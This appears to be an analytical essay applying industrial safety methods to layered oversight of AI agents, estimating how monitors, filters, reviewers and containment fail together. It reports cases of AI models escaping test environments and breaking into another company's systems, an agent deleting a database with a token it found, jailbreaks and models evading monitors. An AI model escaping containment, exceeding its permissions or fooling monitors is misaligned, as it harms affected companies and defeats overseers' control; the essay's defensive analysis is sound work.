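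A developer could likewise ask which layers of an AI stack work by means the agent cannot influence. A monitor reads text the agent wrote, and a human reviewer may rely on the agent's summary. Limits on the agent's permissions apply even if it misleads both. If the token the PocketOS agent found had not allowed deletion, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent intended. But permission systems are software, and a sufficiently capable agent might find a flaw in one. A backup on a disconnected drive is closer to a relief valve, but it limits the damage instead of preventing the deletion.

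### Cyber LOPA

Marszal's review shows whether an intruder could defeat every safeguard, but not how much the risk rises. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, include the intruder in the risk calculation. They start with a plant whose control and safety systems are physically separate, so their hardware fails independently. The two systems still exchange data over a link. An intruder can attack either one directly, or take over one and use the link to reach the other.

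Let c be the probability that a direct attack on the control system succeeds, and s the same for the safety system. Let m be the probability that an intruder who holds the control system gets from there into the safety system, and n the probability of getting across in the other direction. The probability that the intruder ends up with both is

P(both) = c × s + c × (1 − s) × m + s × (1 − c) × n

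The first term is the ordinary product for independent direct attacks. The other two terms come from the link and are zero without it.

Tantawy and colleagues apply the method to the overflow of a chemical reactor, on a test system at Qatar University. Their values are 0.033 for c, 0.003 for s, 0.0426 for m and 0.2813 for n. With these values, the formula gives a probability of about 0.0023 that the intruder gets into both systems. Counting both routes, the intruder gets into the control system with probability 0.034 and into the safety system with probability 0.0044. Multiplying those two figures, as if the systems were independent, gives only 0.00015, which understates the chance of losing both by a factor of about 16.

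The next step is to calculate how reliable the safety system's hardware must be. The company in the example tolerates one overflow in a million years. Ordinary LOPA, which leaves out attacks, requires the safety system to reduce the risk by a factor of 113. Cyber LOPA requires a factor of at least 117 even if nobody can break into the safety system, because an intruder can still make the control system fail. With the attack probabilities above, the required factor rises to about 500.

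Attacks use up part of the accident rate that the company tolerates. Those that begin at the safety system take about 45 per cent of it, and those that come through the control system take another 32 per cent. Only 23 per cent remains for hardware failures, so the hardware has to be much more reliable than it would if there were no attacks.

If direct attacks on the safety system succeed more than about 0.67 per cent of the time, they exceed the tolerated rate by themselves, even if the hardware never fails. Similarly, an AI developer could have a monitor that is excellent at catching mistakes but still inadequate because of the cases in which something works against it.

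The method's weak point is its inputs. Tantawy and colleagues based the attack probabilities on their own penetration tests, a public vulnerability database and judgement, and they offer the case as an illustration. Changing the chance of a direct attack by 0.001 changes the required risk reduction by about 15 per cent when the attack probabilities are small, and by about 80 per cent near the limit.

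### Can deliberate acts have probabilities?

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probabilities can apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker may know exactly what the attack will be, but the system's owner does not know when it will come or what form it will take. Some critics would call such probabilities meaningless because an attacker chooses what to do rather than acting at random. Littlewood and Strigini answer that people once said the same about software, although nobody knows which input a program will receive next.

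Intent changes the sequence of events. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders find a hole, they may use it intensively until someone closes it. The time until the first successful attack can therefore be a more useful measure than an average failure rate.

When Littlewood and Miller's formula is applied to two intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for signs of attack, the averages and the covariance depend on the mix of attacks, which the attackers control. A covariance measured last year may be wrong this year, even if neither detector has changed.

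Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each kind of attack, and choosing each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. They call this tailored diversity. The invented figures below show how it could change a developer's choice of a second layer for monitor A, assuming that the layers miss independently within each kind of action.

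| Kind of harmful action | Share of ordinary cases | A misses | Monitor B misses | Rule layer misses | A and B both miss | A and rule layer both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 2% | 2% | 20% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Less common | 8% | 5% | 4% | 20% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Rare | 2% | 30% | 40% | 5% | 12% | 1.5% |
| All, in the ordinary mix | 100% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 19.7% | 0.29% | 0.47% |

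Monitor B is the better layer to add for ordinary cases. Against an opponent who always chooses the rare kind of action, the rule layer is eight times better, although it misses far more actions overall. The developer can see this without guessing how often an opponent would choose each kind. But the true figure could exceed 1.5 per cent, because an opponent might find especially hard actions within a listed kind or invent a kind that nobody has listed.

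Littlewood and Strigini also argue that how much effort extra layers add for an attacker depends on whether the layers share a defect. For example, thirteen groups of servers hold the master directory of internet addresses. If an attacker had to guess a separate password for each group, attacking all thirteen would take about thirteen times the effort of attacking one. If they all shared a defect, the other twelve would add almost no effort. OscarD's claim that a capable attacker can pass any number of weak layers with little extra effort is therefore true when the layers share a defect, but not when each needs a separate password.

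### Mistakes and deliberate harm as separate scenarios

Much of the disagreement comes from putting two kinds of initiating event into one calculation. In LOPA, deleting a database by mistake and deleting it on purpose belong in separate scenarios because the causes differ, even if the agent runs the same command. Nothing in Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion suggests the agent was trying to evade its overseers. For events like that one, rates measured on ordinary cases are still useful, provided the test cases resemble the real ones.

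The deliberate scenario can still dominate the total when it is rare. Return to the pair of layers that misses 1 per cent of ordinary harmful actions but 83 per cent of those an opponent chooses. If one harmful action in a hundred is deliberate, the overall miss rate is

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.83 ≈ 0.018

which is nearly double the rate for mistakes alone. If the developer wants a joint miss rate of 0.1 per cent, deliberate actions must make up fewer than about one in 830 of the harmful ones, even if the layers catch every mistake. Deliberate harm might also do more damage per action, which this sum ignores.

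Nobody knows the real proportion. Cusimano and Gale point out that process safety has databases of failure frequencies but none exists for cyber attacks, so analysts mostly rank threats against each other. Littlewood and Strigini think forecasts are feasible for vandalism by large crowds, where there is plenty of data, and close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. The first serious attempt by a capable AI system to evade its overseers would be more like the government's attack. For the first scenario, a developer can plant mistakes, measure how often the filter, monitor and reviewer all miss them, and use that rate. For the second, until someone can show how the layers perform against a capable opponent, the developer should credit only the layers that the agent cannot influence.

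## What AI developers claim for their layers

Developers make two claims for layered oversight. The weak claim is that several layers are safer than one. This is almost always true when any layer can block an action. The strong claim is that the layers' miss rates multiply, which is true only if the layers fail independently. Darapaneni and colleagues make the strong claim openly in their worked example. The large AI companies mostly make the weak one, though they sometimes go further and describe layers that catch what others miss.

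The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, reports that developers typically use several mitigations as "complementary layers of protection" and don't rely on any single approach. This is a weak claim, since it can be true even if the layers aren't independent.

An engineer trained in LOPA would ask five things about any such statement: which accident the layers are meant to prevent, how often each layer fails, what the layers share, whether anyone has tested all the layers together, and whether the conclusion comes from multiplying failure rates or from an argument in words.

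### From principles to policies

Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appealed to defence in depth by name in 2025, Google DeepMind when discussing misuse in a paper on technical safety, and OpenAI in its core safety principles. Google DeepMind also described two lines of defence against a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend. Training should make the model safe, and monitoring and access controls should limit the harm even if training fails. In LOPA's terms, that is a claim of independence from the initiating event. This independence was a design aim, and the company would still have to show that a monitor works as well on a misaligned model as on an ordinary one.

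The companies now set out their commitments in longer policies, which they revise often. Google DeepMind published its current policy, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), in April, and Anthropic's, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

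These policies require the company to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability, whereas LOPA starts from a particular accident. The *Preparedness Framework* does define a severe accident, as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An engineer would next ask how often the company would tolerate such an accident.

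The policies also name some of the attackers they cover or exclude. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, the latest version raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The reviewers also complain that the framework "still relies on internal judgment". By contrast, in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it then used (Anthropic, 2026). This clear exclusion is useful to an analyst, who would give the standard no credit against such insiders.

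### Anthropic's plan for four layers

Anthropic described a stack of layers most fully in October 2024, in a non-binding plan for more dangerous models. The plan mainly addressed the misuse of models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its four layers were access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of the model's answers, and a team that responds to new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

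Anthropic described each layer as "designed to catch potential misuse that might pass through previous barriers". This claim is stronger than the weak one because it concerns the cases that earlier layers have missed. Anthropic did not give the share of those cases that the next layer catches, which is the figure needed to support the claim. Its description suggests that the four layers would count as fewer than four independent protection layers in a LOPA calculation.

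The response team, for example, would learn of a new jailbreak either from the slower monitoring or from outsiders who report flaws for a reward. If the monitoring missed a jailbreak and nobody reported it, the team could not respond. The team and the monitoring are therefore one layer for most purposes, although outside reports give the team a partial second source of information.

The slower monitoring doesn't delay the model's answer, so it can't prevent harm from a single answer. It can stop a user who needs weeks of help, and an analyst could give it credit in that scenario.

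Anthropic also planned to retrain the real-time filters on what the monitoring found. This is good practice, since the filters learn to stop attacks that once got through. But attacks that the monitoring misses don't enter the training data this way, so over time the filters may come to miss the same attacks. Anthropic planned to use reports from outsiders and its own testers as well, which should reduce the problem.

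Anthropic intended to relax some safeguards for trusted partners, such as safety researchers, and to rely on vetting instead. For those partners, access controls would replace some of the other protection rather than add a layer to it.

Anthropic was describing what it intended to build and never claimed that the four layers' failure rates could be multiplied together, so none of this makes the plan a bad one.

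### OpenAI's three safeguards

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a detailed account of its layers. It lists "three reinforcing safeguards": monitoring, alignment (training the model to behave as intended) and security measures that limit what the model can reach.

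"Reinforcing" is a fair description, but it doesn't mean independent. OpenAI trains its models to be honest about their actions, and its monitors read the models' reasoning where they can, so an honest model is easier to monitor. If alignment training fails and produces a deceptive model, the monitors may become less effective when they are needed most, so both safeguards can fail together.

OpenAI comes closest to claiming independence in its description of the barriers between its research systems and the internet. It designed them so that "a single compromise of a workload or supporting service" would not be enough to let a model out. At least two faults would then be needed to defeat the stack, by He and Yu's count. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable services that several systems shared, as an engineer would want. The design rule doesn't establish how likely two compromises are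 to happen together, though, and a model that finds a flaw in one service may find the same flaw in another.

OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and considers this crucial for safeguards to keep up with capabilities. That may be right, since human teams would struggle to match the speed of a model attacking computer systems. But as this happens, a different kind of dependence could grow. If the defending models come from the same family as the model they guard against, all three safeguards could share its blind spots.

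OpenAI gave target times for its monitoring but did not say how often the monitoring misses concerning activity. In August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting such activity, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, counts the 30 minutes from the activity itself. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was a false alarm, and were otherwise expected to pause the work. An hour may be soon enough to interrupt a long attack on another company, but not to stop a single quick command.

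OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a faster arrangement in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), work now pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet, and staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. If the stopping system becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops, much as a plant trips automatically in a power cut.

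Containment and monitoring have had at least one real test, in which containment failed but monitoring worked. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI's monitors detected it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

One case is weak evidence about the rate, but there may be many more. EconoTimes also reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents allegedly escaped their test environments. If the figure is right, the share of those escapes that monitors caught in time would indicate the stack's reliability better than anything OpenAI has published about its design.

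### One estimate behind every layer

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The monitor's miss rate was irrelevant because the monitor never received the model's actions.

The explanation also points to a possible common cause of failure, because OpenAI adapts its safeguards to each model's capabilities. If OpenAI uses one estimate of those capabilities to decide whether the monitor runs, how strong the containment is and how much testing the model gets, an estimate that is too low weakens all three at once, even if the layers share no software, staff or data.

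Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also tied safeguards to capability thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for the threshold to be crossed. This is a good approach because the extra scrutiny no longer depends on one decision.

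Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a full stack misses 1 per cent of harmful actions, while the basic safeguards on a supposedly weaker model miss 50 per cent. If the company underestimates one model in twenty, and all the models attempt equally many harmful actions, the average miss rate is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.035

That is three and a half times the rate for the full stack, and only better estimates or stronger basic safeguards, not improvements to the stack, can bring it below 2.5 per cent.

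The computing that monitoring requires is one reason to keep making the distinction. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. In August OpenAI required monitoring for training and tests that involved tools, but only for models above a certain capability. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, so much less now depends on the estimate of a model's capability.

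### Measuring one layer and measuring the stack

Developers publish failure rates for single layers. In September 2026 OpenAI described its protection against misuse as a stack of trained refusals, filters, and later detection of abuse. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests that got past the refusals fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

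Multiplying the layers' failure rates correctly shows that the whole stack became nearly five times safer only if the filters still catch the same share of the jailbreaks that get past the refusals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 jailbreaks fool the filters, and those 20 also fool the refusals of both models. The stack then lets through 20 jailbreaks with either model, because the filters were already stopping the 325 additional jailbreaks that Astra's new training taught it to refuse.

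In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), outside testers received versions of one model with different safeguards: one with the biological filters off, one with neither filters nor trained refusals, and others with full production safeguards. They could therefore examine the trained refusals alone and all the safeguards together.

With the filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests in the same condition. The versions with production safeguards refused throughout. The filters were presumably responsible for almost all of the early version's refusals, so users would have had only one working layer of the two OpenAI described. Tests of the production version alone would not have revealed this.

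SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied a version of the model that refused every request in the test without help from the filters, and released the model publicly on 17 November. The episode shows why a developer needs to test each layer separately as well as the whole stack. A test of the whole stack measures the joint miss rate, but the loss of one layer can go unnoticed until another fails. The episode is also some evidence that the layers are independent, because the filters kept working when the model's refusals failed.

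OpenAI has also tested its monitors against models that try to avoid them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separately covers how easily a monitor can follow the model in ordinary conditions and how well the model can evade a monitor. This matches the distinction between mistakes and deliberate harm.

### Risk reports and safety cases

A document about the remaining risk is the natural place to combine the evidence on separate layers. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required Risk Reports, which the company says quantify risk "across all our deployed models". In the first report, Anthropic considers several kinds of catastrophic risk in light of its models' abilities and its safeguards.

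Anyone who estimates the risk that remains after several safeguards has to make an assumption about how the safeguards fail together, even if it stays unwritten. A reviewer who sees only the final number can't tell how much independence the estimate relies on. Anthropic's policy now provides for outside reviewers, approved by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who would be well placed to ask for the assumption.

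OpenAI's proposal is closer to engineering practice, and it is more modest and more accurate than the strong claim. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

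The table sets the fullest descriptions of a stack beside the tests of the Astra models.

| Question | Anthropic's four-layer plan, 2024 | OpenAI's three safeguards, August 2026 | Tests of Astra models, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which accident? | Misuse, mainly for weapons of mass destruction | Unauthorised access, data theft, destruction, evading safeguards | Cyber and biological misuse |
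| A failure rate for each layer? | No | No | For refusals only: 8.5% in cyber tests |
| What do the layers share? | Partly: one layer's findings train another | Partly: OpenAI removed some shared services | Partly: filters held when refusals failed |
| A test of the whole stack? | Planned attacks by testers | Simulated attacks on the barriers | Yes, for biology, with and without filters |
| Multiplication or words? | Words | Words | Separate results for each version |

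Anthropic and OpenAI both make the weak claim and add a design aim. Anthropic wants its layers to catch what earlier ones miss, and OpenAI wants its barriers to survive any single compromise. Google DeepMind does the same in its 2025 paper, which aims for monitoring that works even when alignment has failed. None of the three companies multiplies its layers' miss rates together in these statements.

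### What the law requires

OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the companies' voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A question that those frameworks leave out could therefore easily be missing from the laws as well.

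SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit requirement as a first for any state.

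None of these duties in itself requires measuring how often layers fail together. Incident reports come closest, because a serious incident usually means that harm got past every layer. But they give only the number of joint failures. To calculate a joint miss rate, a regulator would also need to know how many harmful actions the layers faced, including those they stopped.

The Illinois audits could help more, depending on what the auditors examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework may confirm that a filter, a monitor and a reviewer exist. An auditor in a chemical plant would also ask for evidence to support the credit the company claims for each layer and for the layers combined.

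Meeting a legal standard also doesn't show that the layers are adequate. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a safety framework template based mainly on the European code and secondarily on SB 53 (METR, 2025). It said it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

The International AI Safety Report summarises research and doesn't set rules. Its 2025 edition, as quoted by Dung and Mai, concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". This finding is a good reason to use several methods, but it supports only the weak claim.

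Companies' claims about their layers may soon matter in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and made misleading public statements about safety. OpenAI may yet rebut these allegations. A company that has claimed only that several layers are safer than one has much less to prove than a company that has published a combined miss rate calculated by multiplying the miss rates of its layers.

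## How much credit a stack of AI layers should get

A company that wants to publish a defensible figure for its whole stack has to give the stack less credit than it would get from multiplying the layers' separate miss rates. Engineers have at least six ways to make this adjustment, and for the same stack, the most generous can give more than a hundred times as much credit as the strictest.

### One stack, four answers

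An example stack has a rule layer that misses 0.134 of harmful actions, two monitors that each miss 0.105, and a human reviewer who misses 0.1. The first rate is from Yang's rule layer, the monitors' rates are from Haiku and Opus, and the reviewer's rate is the usual limit for a plant operator. Nobody has tested this combination, so the results below are an illustration, not an estimate for any real system.

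If all four layers miss independently, their joint miss rate is

0.134 × 0.105 × 0.105 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00015

or about 1 in 6,800. But two monitors of the same general kind tend to miss the same actions. Counting them as one layer removes a factor of 0.105 and leaves 1 in 710.

If the reviewer relies on the monitor, either by seeing only what it escalates or by accepting its verdicts, the reviewer gets no separate credit. That leaves the rule layer and one monitor, which together miss 0.134 × 0.105, or 1 in 71.

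Finally, if the company's agents start doing cloud work that the rule writers did not plan for, the rule layer misses 52.9% of harmful actions. If the monitor still misses 10.5%, the stack lets through 1 in 18.

A layer performs worse only in the last of these steps. The two steps before it reduce the credit by a factor of 95 without changing any layer's own miss rate.

Holding the monitor's rate fixed is a simplification. In Yang's cloud collection, Opus let through one of 87 harmful actions, and the rule layer missed that one too. Both layers therefore missed 1 in 87, much better than 1 in 18, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 1 in 19.

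### Counting dependent layers once

The simplest way to discount a stack is to group the layers that share a model, a data source or a team, and give credit only to the best layer in each group. A developer can do this before building anything, because it requires a list of what the layers share but no joint tests.

The method can give too little credit or too much. Haiku caught 30 of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, and counting the pair as one layer gives no credit for them. The method also puts no limit on the product of the groups. The figure of 1 in 710 still rests on the assumption that the rule layer, the monitors and the reviewer are fully independent of each other, which a list of shared parts cannot establish.

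### Capping the credit

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for automatic shutdown systems, caps the risk reduction an analyst may claim for a plant's ordinary control system at a factor of ten, even if calculations show a larger reduction. A plant may claim the full factor of ten only if it documents and tests the equipment well enough to support it. Ed Marszal, a member of one of the committees that work on the standard, explains this clause in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis.

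The standard also limits how many protection layers in one accident scenario can run through the same control system. The analyst can count up to two if something else starts the accident, such as a pump failure, but only one if the control system itself starts it. Marszal checked this limit with fault trees and found that two layers with separate sensors, wiring cards and valves can together reduce risk by a factor of 100 even if they share a processor, but not by a factor of 1,000, because the processor fails too often.

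A backup controller gets no extra credit because it takes over only when the system detects a fault in the main controller. An undetected fault therefore disables both. A spare copy of a monitor that starts when the first one times out has the same limitation. It keeps the service running but doesn't catch harmful actions that the first copy wrongly cleared.

An AI agent and its checks often run on one platform, and the agent's own error often starts the accident. By analogy with the control system, an analyst would count only one layer on that platform and credit it with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most.

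Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) caps the reliability that can be claimed for a safety system according to its type. It usually accepts claims of between 1 failure in 1,000 demands and 1 in 100,000 for a single system, however much redundancy or diversity the system contains. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets tighter limits for software. The best justifiable claim for one computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and the starting point, without a special justification, is about 3 in 10.

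A lesser-known rule in the same guide is the closest existing match for a stack of AI checks. Some plants claim a little risk reduction from each of several low-integrity computer systems, such as those that control ordinary operations. ONR worries that the combined claim is too high, because it is hard to tell whether software faults would make several systems fail together. It tells inspectors to accept a combined claim no better than about 1 in 10. A company that wants more credit should consider justifying each system as a full safety system.

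AI developers should not claim the limit of 1 in 10,000 without the evidence to support it. For a system at that level, ONR expects source code analysis, checks by a team independent of the supplier, and extensive testing. Nobody can yet analyse a language model's learned weights the way engineers analyse source code.

Any cap ignores evidence about the particular stack, so it may undervalue a good one. A developer may also treat the cap as an entitlement and claim a factor of ten for a layer whose performance does not justify it. In the example, the rule layer and each monitor miss slightly more than one action in ten, so none of them would qualify for a factor of ten alone.

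### Beta factors and event trees

A beta factor is the analyst's estimate of the share of misses that come from causes that defeat every layer at once. Suppose that share is 5 per cent of the reviewer's misses, the top of the range that the international standard expects for diverse electronics. The shared part of the joint miss rate is then 0.005. The rest adds only about 0.0001, so the stack misses about 1 in 195.

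The joint miss rate depends almost entirely on the share of the reviewer's misses whose cause also defeats the other three layers. If that share were just one in 680, the joint miss rate would be double the product of the four layers' separate miss rates. A share that small is hard to estimate without records of joint failures, which AI developers rarely have.

An event tree replaces that single number with a separate miss rate at each step:

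P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed) × P(C misses | A and B missed) × …

In the example, Opus misses a fraction 0.105 of harmful actions. Haiku missed 29 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, so the calculation uses a miss rate of 0.49 for Haiku, not 0.105. If the rule layer and the reviewer keep their ordinary miss rates, the whole stack misses 1 in 1,400 harmful actions. If the reviewer instead approves 60 per cent of the harmful actions that both monitors have cleared, the stack misses 1 in 240.

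This method is the most informative because it shows which layers lose their value when they follow others, but it uses up test cases quickly. Yang began with 560 harmful actions, of which 29 got past both monitors. A rule layer that missed 13.4 per cent of those would leave about four cases for estimating the reviewer's miss rate. A developer can collect more actions that the monitors miss and test the later layers on them, provided these resemble the actions the monitors miss in real use.

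Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same chain of conditional probabilities to AI agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They note that each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so ordinary statistical limits, which assume independent cases, do not apply directly.

Their other formulas do not apply to a stack of redundant checks. One of their layers checks an agent's plan against its instructions and policies, another checks that the agent is in surroundings where it is certified to act, and a third controls its movements. The system is safe only if all three succeed. If the layers tend to fail at the same time, the system fails less often than it would if they failed independently, so assuming independence makes it look less safe than it is. In a stack where any layer can block an action, the same assumption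 makes the stack look safer than it is.

### Measuring the stack, and the limit of testing

A developer can avoid modelling the dependence between layers by sending every test case to every layer and counting the cases that all the layers miss. The developer should then claim the upper confidence limit on the joint miss rate, not the observed rate.

With escalations counted as misses, the rule layer and four monitors in Yang's full stack should have let through about 1 harmful action in 26,000 if their errors were independent. They actually let through 2 of 560, or 1 in 280, about 90 times as many. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on that rate is 1 in 89.

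A perfect test result also has an upper limit. If a stack's true joint miss rate is p, it will pass n independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent limit is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tests, p is 0.0099, so a stack that lets through nearly 1 per cent of harmful actions would still pass every test about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a useful approximation of p.

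| Joint miss rate to support | Tests without a joint miss (95% confidence) | Tests without a joint miss (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The developer would need about 20,300 tests without a joint miss to support the plain product of 1 in 6,800. A single joint miss raises the number of tests needed to support 1 in 100 from 299 to 473.

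The number of tests needed to support a claimed failure rate depends on the confidence level. For a claim of 1 in 10,000 used to justify a safety system, ONR expects about 46,000 failure-free tests, which corresponds to 99 per cent confidence. For a best estimate in a wider risk model, it accepts 50 per cent confidence, which takes only about 7,000. If a company publishes a joint miss rate without its confidence level, the amount of testing behind it could therefore differ by a factor of more than six.

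The formula also assumes good tests. ONR wants them to occur in the same proportions as real demands, to be independent of one another, and to run on the exact configuration that the plant will use. It also warns that deciding whether the system passed each test can be difficult. If a developer produced 300 harmful commands by rewording 30 originals ten times each, they might be worth little more than 30 tests, and the limit would then be nearly 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

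Including the human reviewer in the test is harder still. Planted commands have to be rare, or the reviewer will start to expect them. If one prompt in fifty contains a planted command, testing 300 of them takes 15,000 prompts, and the reviewer may be less attentive by the end. To claim a failure rate much below 1 in 100, a developer would probably have to test the automatic layers together on a large set and test the reviewer separately on the actions that get past them.

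### Assuming the worst

A developer who knows nothing about how the layers fail together can assume the worst case, where every other layer fails whenever the best one does, and claim only the best layer's credit. In the example, that credit is 1 in 10.

Crediting the stack with only its best layer requires a miss rate for just that layer, and unexpected correlation between layers can't make the result wrong. But it ignores any benefit from the other layers, and it gives too much credit if the best layer's miss rate is underestimated. If the reviewer in the example turned out to approve nearly everything, the best layer would be a monitor, and the stack's miss rate would be 0.105.

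The methods give these results for the same four layers:

| Method | Data it needs | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything | Each layer's miss rate | 1 in 6,800 |
| Event tree | Each layer's miss rate on what earlier layers missed | 1 in 1,400, or 1 in 240 if the reviewer trusts the monitors |
| Count the monitors once | A list of what the layers share | 1 in 710 |
| Beta factor of 5 per cent | Records of joint failures | 1 in 195 |
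| Measure the stack | 300 joint tests without a miss (supposed here) | Below 1 in 100, at 95% confidence |
| Cap at a factor of ten | A justification for the factor of ten | 1 in 10 |
| Assume the worst dependence | The best layer's miss rate | 1 in 10 |

For ordinary mistakes, the measured limit deserves the most weight, because a joint test includes the effect of every shared cause in the test cases, even those nobody thought to list. The other methods are useful when there is no joint test. Counting layers once helps a designer choose between stacks, and an event tree helps find the layer that adds least. If the agents start a kind of work the test didn't cover, the developer should go back to assuming the worst and use the best layer's miss rate on that kind of work.

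A cap remains useful even with good measurements, because models, prompts and tasks change after the test. The cautious course is to claim the smaller of the measured credit and the cap.

### A simple second layer that might be perfect

It is hard to support a claim much stronger than 1 in 1,000 with any of these methods. But at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor, the two together had to fail no more than once in ten million demands, according to ONR. The engineers typically split this into 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary.

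Multiplying those figures was acceptable because the two systems were so different. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, while the secondary is simple, hard-wired equipment. ONR says it "remains an open question despite significant research" whether anyone can justify the same multiplication for two complex computer systems. Where a plant needs more reliability than one computer system can offer, ONR normally expects the second system to be simple hardware. It may accept two different computer systems, but only after a case-by-case assessment.

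The dispute over Sizewell B led to a way of multiplying that does not require independent failures. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A, which certainly has faults, and a channel B so simple that it might have none. ("Channel" is their word for each of the two systems.) Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B contains any fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. Then

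P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The pair cannot fail if B is perfect, and if B is imperfect, the worst case is that B fails every time A does. So at worst, the pair fails whenever A fails and B is imperfect. Those two events are independent once pA and pB are known, because B was built with or without a fault before the next demand arrived.

The formula looks like the plain product, but pB is the chance that B is capable of failing at all, rather than how often it fails.

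For this reason, the argument can't justify any credit for Yang's rule layer. The layer missed 75 harmful actions, so it is certainly imperfect, pB is 1, and the formula gives only the monitor's own miss rate. The same is true of almost any list of text patterns meant to recognise harmful commands in general, since people can word a command in endless ways.

The argument could apply to a rule layer whose task was narrow enough to specify completely. For example, a small permission check might refuse every request to delete live storage, regardless of the request's wording or the access token used. Covering every token matters because the PocketOS agent used one it had found in an unrelated file. A check that covered only the agent's own token could have worked as written and still allowed the deletion. Yang did not test permission checks of this kind, so the results for text patterns provide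 little evidence for or against them.

To justify a low pB, Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification that correctly captures the dangerous failures, a proof that the software meets it, and tests that find no failures. The two channels should also share as little machinery as possible. They cite a 2008 Airbus accident near Learmonth, Australia, where a poor algorithm for handling sensor data had no separate backup. A permission check and a monitor that both receive commands through one faulty translator would likewise have no backup for the translator's errors.

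Suppose a developer has good reason to put the chance of any dangerous fault in the permission check at 5 per cent. With a monitor whose miss rate is 0.105, the bound is 0.105 × 0.05, or about 1 in 190. That figure averages over two very different cases. There is a 95 per cent chance that no prohibited deletion will ever get through, and a 5 per cent chance that the stack may be no better than the monitor alone.

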